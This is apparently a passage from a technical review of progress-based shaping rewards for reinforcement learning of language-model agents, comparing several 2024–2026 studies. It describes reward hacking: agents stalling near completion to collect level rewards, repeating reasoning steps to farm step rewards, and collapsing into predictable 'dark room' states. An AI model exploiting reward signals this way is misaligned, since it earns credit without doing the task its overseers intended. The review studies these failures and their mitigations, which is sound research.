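Training would favour A, even though B succeeds twice as often. Hu and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen only if the pass rates differ by less than λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.2 for the weight they use.

This leaves some room for stagnation. A robot trained with this reward would earn 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 if it held its peg at the hole until time ran out. If a failed insertion left it with a score of 0, trying would earn 1.25p on average, where p is its chance of success, so it should try only if p exceeded 0.18. A smaller weight lowers this threshold, to 0.043 at λ = 0.05. Stagnation is probably less of a risk for an agent that works on files, since it can usually save a copy before a risky change.

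Agents submit their work in a separate action, which the score does not cover. In one group of eight attempts at the retail task, two agents submitted an incomplete database, five filled their context window (the amount of text the model can take in), and one built a complete database but never submitted it. That last attempt had a score of 1 and no outcome reward, but its total would still have been the highest in the group. Training on this group would therefore have reinforced everything it did, including not submitting. Training can correct this only if a later attempt submits a correct database.

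### Gains from the progress reward

Hu and colleagues trained models on 1,170 generated tasks. They tested one with 27 billion parameters on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, with five attempts at each task. The share of tasks it solved at least once rose from 17% to 28%, the same share as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, its success rate per attempt rose from 4% to 10%. Both comparisons are with the model before this training, so the gains combine the effect of the reward with that of the new training tasks.

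A smaller experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model kept the tasks the same and varied the reward.

| Reward in training | Mean score | Tasks solved in five attempts | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | – |
| Outcome only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
| Outcome and progress difference | 0.29 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |
| Outcome and progress level | 0.29 | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |

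The number of solved tasks differs by only one. The rise in the mean score, which includes partial credit, is better evidence that the progress reward taught the model something, although a reward for partial progress should raise partial credit. The progress reward more clearly saves computation, because the training program discards groups in which all totals are equal and samples new ones, and it does this far more often when only success is rewarded.

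Agents that received the progress level did as well on the mean score, but their attempts were longer and more of them ran out of context before submitting. Robots given a level reward stall in a similar way, but through a different mechanism. With γ = 0, these agents could not gain by planning to collect more reward later. Instead, training credited each action with the score of the state that followed it, so rereading a file when the database is 90% complete would earn a credit of 0.9 despite achieving nothing.

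Higher progress also may not always lead to completion. Hu and colleagues graded 96 attempts at the retail task by the untrained 27-billion-parameter model and 96 by the trained one. Progress varied within every group of eight attempts, so the progress reward gave a usable signal where the outcome reward gave none. But neither model earned the outcome reward on any attempt.

### A reward of 0.1 that took over training

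When every attempt in a group fails, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the shaping weight λ, so the shaping reward determines the whole update however small λ is. Suppose the shaping totals of four failed attempts are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the designer cuts λ to a tenth of its value, the totals become 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0, but the advantages don't change.

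In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested a progress reward that had little to do with the task. The agents played ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, for up to 50 steps per episode and received a reward of 10 for success. At each step, the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent received 0.1 times the change in this score from one step to the next. These rewards add up to at most 0.1 over an episode, or 1% of the reward for success.

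Training collapsed in all eleven runs that kept this reward throughout, with the division in place and no safeguard against failed groups. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting perfectly but never succeeding, and their episodes ran to the step limit. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 34% success after 25 training steps, began to decline after about 45 and fell to zero by step 85. The title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that acts to avoid surprises does not just sit in a dark room. These agents drifted towards familiar states, where their next observation was easy to predict. Once every attempt failed and every prediction was right, the rewards no longer differed, so they gave the model no signal for leaving those states.

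The table shows the final success rate for variants of the same 4-billion-parameter set-up.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 49.5% |
| With prediction reward | 1.0% |
| With prediction reward at a tenth of the weight | 1.0% |
| With prediction reward, leaving out groups where all fail | 39.6% |
| With prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
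| Outcome reward only, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| With a random reward of the same variance | 23.4% |

Most of these figures come from single runs with a standard error of about 3 points, but the collapse is far too large to be noise. Removing the division eliminated the collapse, even though the reward was still irrelevant to the task. In the last two rows without division, the prediction reward no longer caused a collapse, but it brought no benefit either. The random reward slowed learning badly without causing a collapse, probably because the agent could not learn to control it.

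The timing of the prediction reward's removal also mattered. Gradually reducing the reward to zero did not help a run that had already started to decline, and removing it early, during the initial rise, left the agent at 40.1%. AtomicRL's annealed robot reward carries the same risk.

The 1999 theorem's guarantee would not have covered these agents even without the division, because the score depends on what the agent predicted and so is not a fixed potential over states.

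Hu and colleagues cite this collapse and argue that their own reward is safe because its score measures true progress. That is plausible, but Wang's evidence points at least as strongly to division by the standard deviation as the cause. Hu and colleagues describe subtracting the group average from each turn's return without this division, and removing it prevented the collapse in ALFWorld. An experiment that combined accurate progress scores with the division would show how much accuracy alone protects against collapse.

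### Using progress only to break ties

Zhou and Li limit the progress signal to cases where the outcome reward cannot distinguish between actions. Their method builds on GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares attempts that pass through the same state. If the attempts went on to earn different returns from that state, the method uses those returns. If all the returns were equal, it scores each action by

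γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The potential combines milestones (such as holding the right object), how often attempts that passed through similar states succeeded, and a penalty for going in circles. The method gives this term less weight as the success rate rises.

Zhou and Li use the familiar shaping formula as an advantage rather than a reward, so the proof of policy invariance does not apply. With an ordinary shaping reward, a robot that withdraws a jammed peg loses 0.405 at once and recovers most of it later. When the difference in potential is itself the advantage, later gains cannot offset the loss, so training discourages the withdrawal. Using the difference this way would be harmless if Φ were the ideal potential V*, because a correct withdrawal would not lower V*.

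A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way had a success rate 4.4 percentage points higher than with GiGPO on ALFWorld and 5.3 points higher on WebShop. With 7 billion parameters, the gains shrank to 1.1 and 2.7 points, so the method helped most where failed groups are common. The smaller model reached 40% success on ALFWorld after 52 training steps, compared with 62 for GiGPO and 73 for GRPO. Zhou and Li also report that attempts passing through states with the highest potential succeeded 94.5% of the time, against 34.6% for the lowest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the potential is calculated partly from past success.

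### Paying for the same progress twice

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that language models rewarded for individual steps in mathematical reasoning learned to gain reward by repeating steps that added nothing. If a step scores 0.8, writing it ten times gives a total reward of 8. Rewarding the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps bounded the total, because repeating a step leaves the score unchanged and so adds no reward. However, the collapse in ALFWorld shows that bounding the total reward does not bound the advantage once training divides by the standard deviation.

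Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, apply differences to agents that inspect images, use tools and store notes on what they have seen. They represent each task as a graph of subgoals. A subgoal counts as complete only if the agent has valid evidence for it and has completed everything it depends on. With |V| subgoals of equal weight, the reward for an action is

change in the completed share − (1/|V| if the action was an error)

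The training score also gives partial credit when the agent retrieves a stored note that it needs. In a task with ten subgoals, completing one earns 0.1 and a mistake subtracts 0.1. If the agent completes a subgoal on the fifth of 20 actions and keeps it, the difference reward gives 0.1 once, while a reward for the level of progress gives 0.1 on each of the 16 actions from the fifth to the last, for a total of 1.6. If the agent loses a subgoal and completes it again, the two changes cancel, but the penalties for any mistakes along the way remain.

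Penalizing errors can give an agent a new reason to stop before answering. The final answer is itself a subgoal, so in this task a correct answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.1. An agent that can give no answer without penalty should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure. A separate outcome reward for a correct answer would lower this threshold, for example to about 8% if the reward were 1.

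A model with 7 billion parameters completed 60.0% of 200 test tasks with the full method and 48.5% with ordinary GRPO. The reward may not explain the whole gap, because Chen and colleagues also changed how training weights each action. In a more direct comparison on 500 tasks, rewarding changes in progress beat rewarding the level of progress by 3.2 percentage points, or 16 tasks. This supports the difference reward, but the advantage is much smaller than the calculations for the peg would suggest. This may be partly because the training rule doesn't add up future rewards, which gives the agent less reason to plan for a long wait. The rule compares each action with others at a similar stage and gives it a positive weight only if its own reward is positive.

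Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, prevent repeated credit in another way. They take the longest successful attempt in a group as a reference and use a second model to judge how similar each step of a failed attempt is to each reference step. A step in the failed attempt earns credit if it is similar enough to a reference step that comes after every reference step already credited. Suppose that in the reference attempt the agent finds a mug, cools it in the fridge and puts it on the counter. If the agent in a failed attempt finds the mug and then walks up to it ten more times, it gets credit only once, for finding the mug.

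This works like the rule that rewards only new records and has the same flaw, since an agent that loses the mug keeps its credit. The method limits the effect of this flaw by adding credit only to the comparison between individual steps. It leaves the comparison between whole attempts unchanged, so a failed attempt still counts as a failure. It also needs at least one successful attempt as a reference, so it can't help when every attempt in the group fails.

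With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method reached 93.7% success on ALFWorld and 74.8% on WebShop, compared with 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO. Xu and colleagues used the same settings as GiGPO but took GiGPO's results from the original paper, so differences between the two sets of runs could explain part of the gain.

### How often nearly finished attempts fail

Whether a progress score encourages stagnation depends partly on how often attempts score high without finishing the task. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the high-progress failure rate, which is the share of attempts with a final score above 0.8 that fail. If 50 attempts end above 0.8 and 10 of them fail, the rate is 20%.

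The study's agents fill in forms, place orders and change records on simulated websites. The policy is a network with fewer than 10 million parameters that chooses among the clickable elements of a page. It is not a language model, but its tasks are similar to those of language-model agents. The study compared three progress scores. The first counts visible activity, such as clicks and edits. The second comes from a language model that judges the rendered page, and the third checks the website's database for conditions that the task requires.

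The database score had a much lower high-progress failure rate than the other two. The language model gave high scores to pages that looked right even when hidden fields in the database were wrong, an error similar to scoring a resting peg as inserted.

The rate does not separate stalling from other failures. A failed attempt may end with a high score because the agent waited, ran out of time or made a mistake at the last step. The attempts also came from partly trained agents. An agent trained for longer against a faulty score has more opportunity to find states where the score is wrong, so its failure rate could be higher.

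The training reward also uses the database score, and it has the form that can make stalling optimal. The agent receives 1 for success plus 0.5 times the undiscounted change in progress, with a discount factor of 0.99. By the earlier decomposition, this includes a reward of 0.005 times the current score at every step. But each step also carries a penalty of 0.01, which is at least twice that reward, so waiting produces a net loss at every level of progress. A small step penalty can thus offset the error from the missing discount if it is large enough for the weight and the discount factor. On held-out websites, agents trained with the progress reward succeeded in 58.7% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for agents trained without it.

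Wang and colleagues use a related warning sign when a language model writes the reward function for small grid-world agents. After a short trial run, their system flags any reward function with a mean shaped return above 0.5 and a success rate below 20%, and returns it to the language model for revision. The check takes little computation and needs only a reliable test of success. It sometimes raises false alarms, because an agent that is learning well can also collect shaping reward early in training, before it first completes the task.
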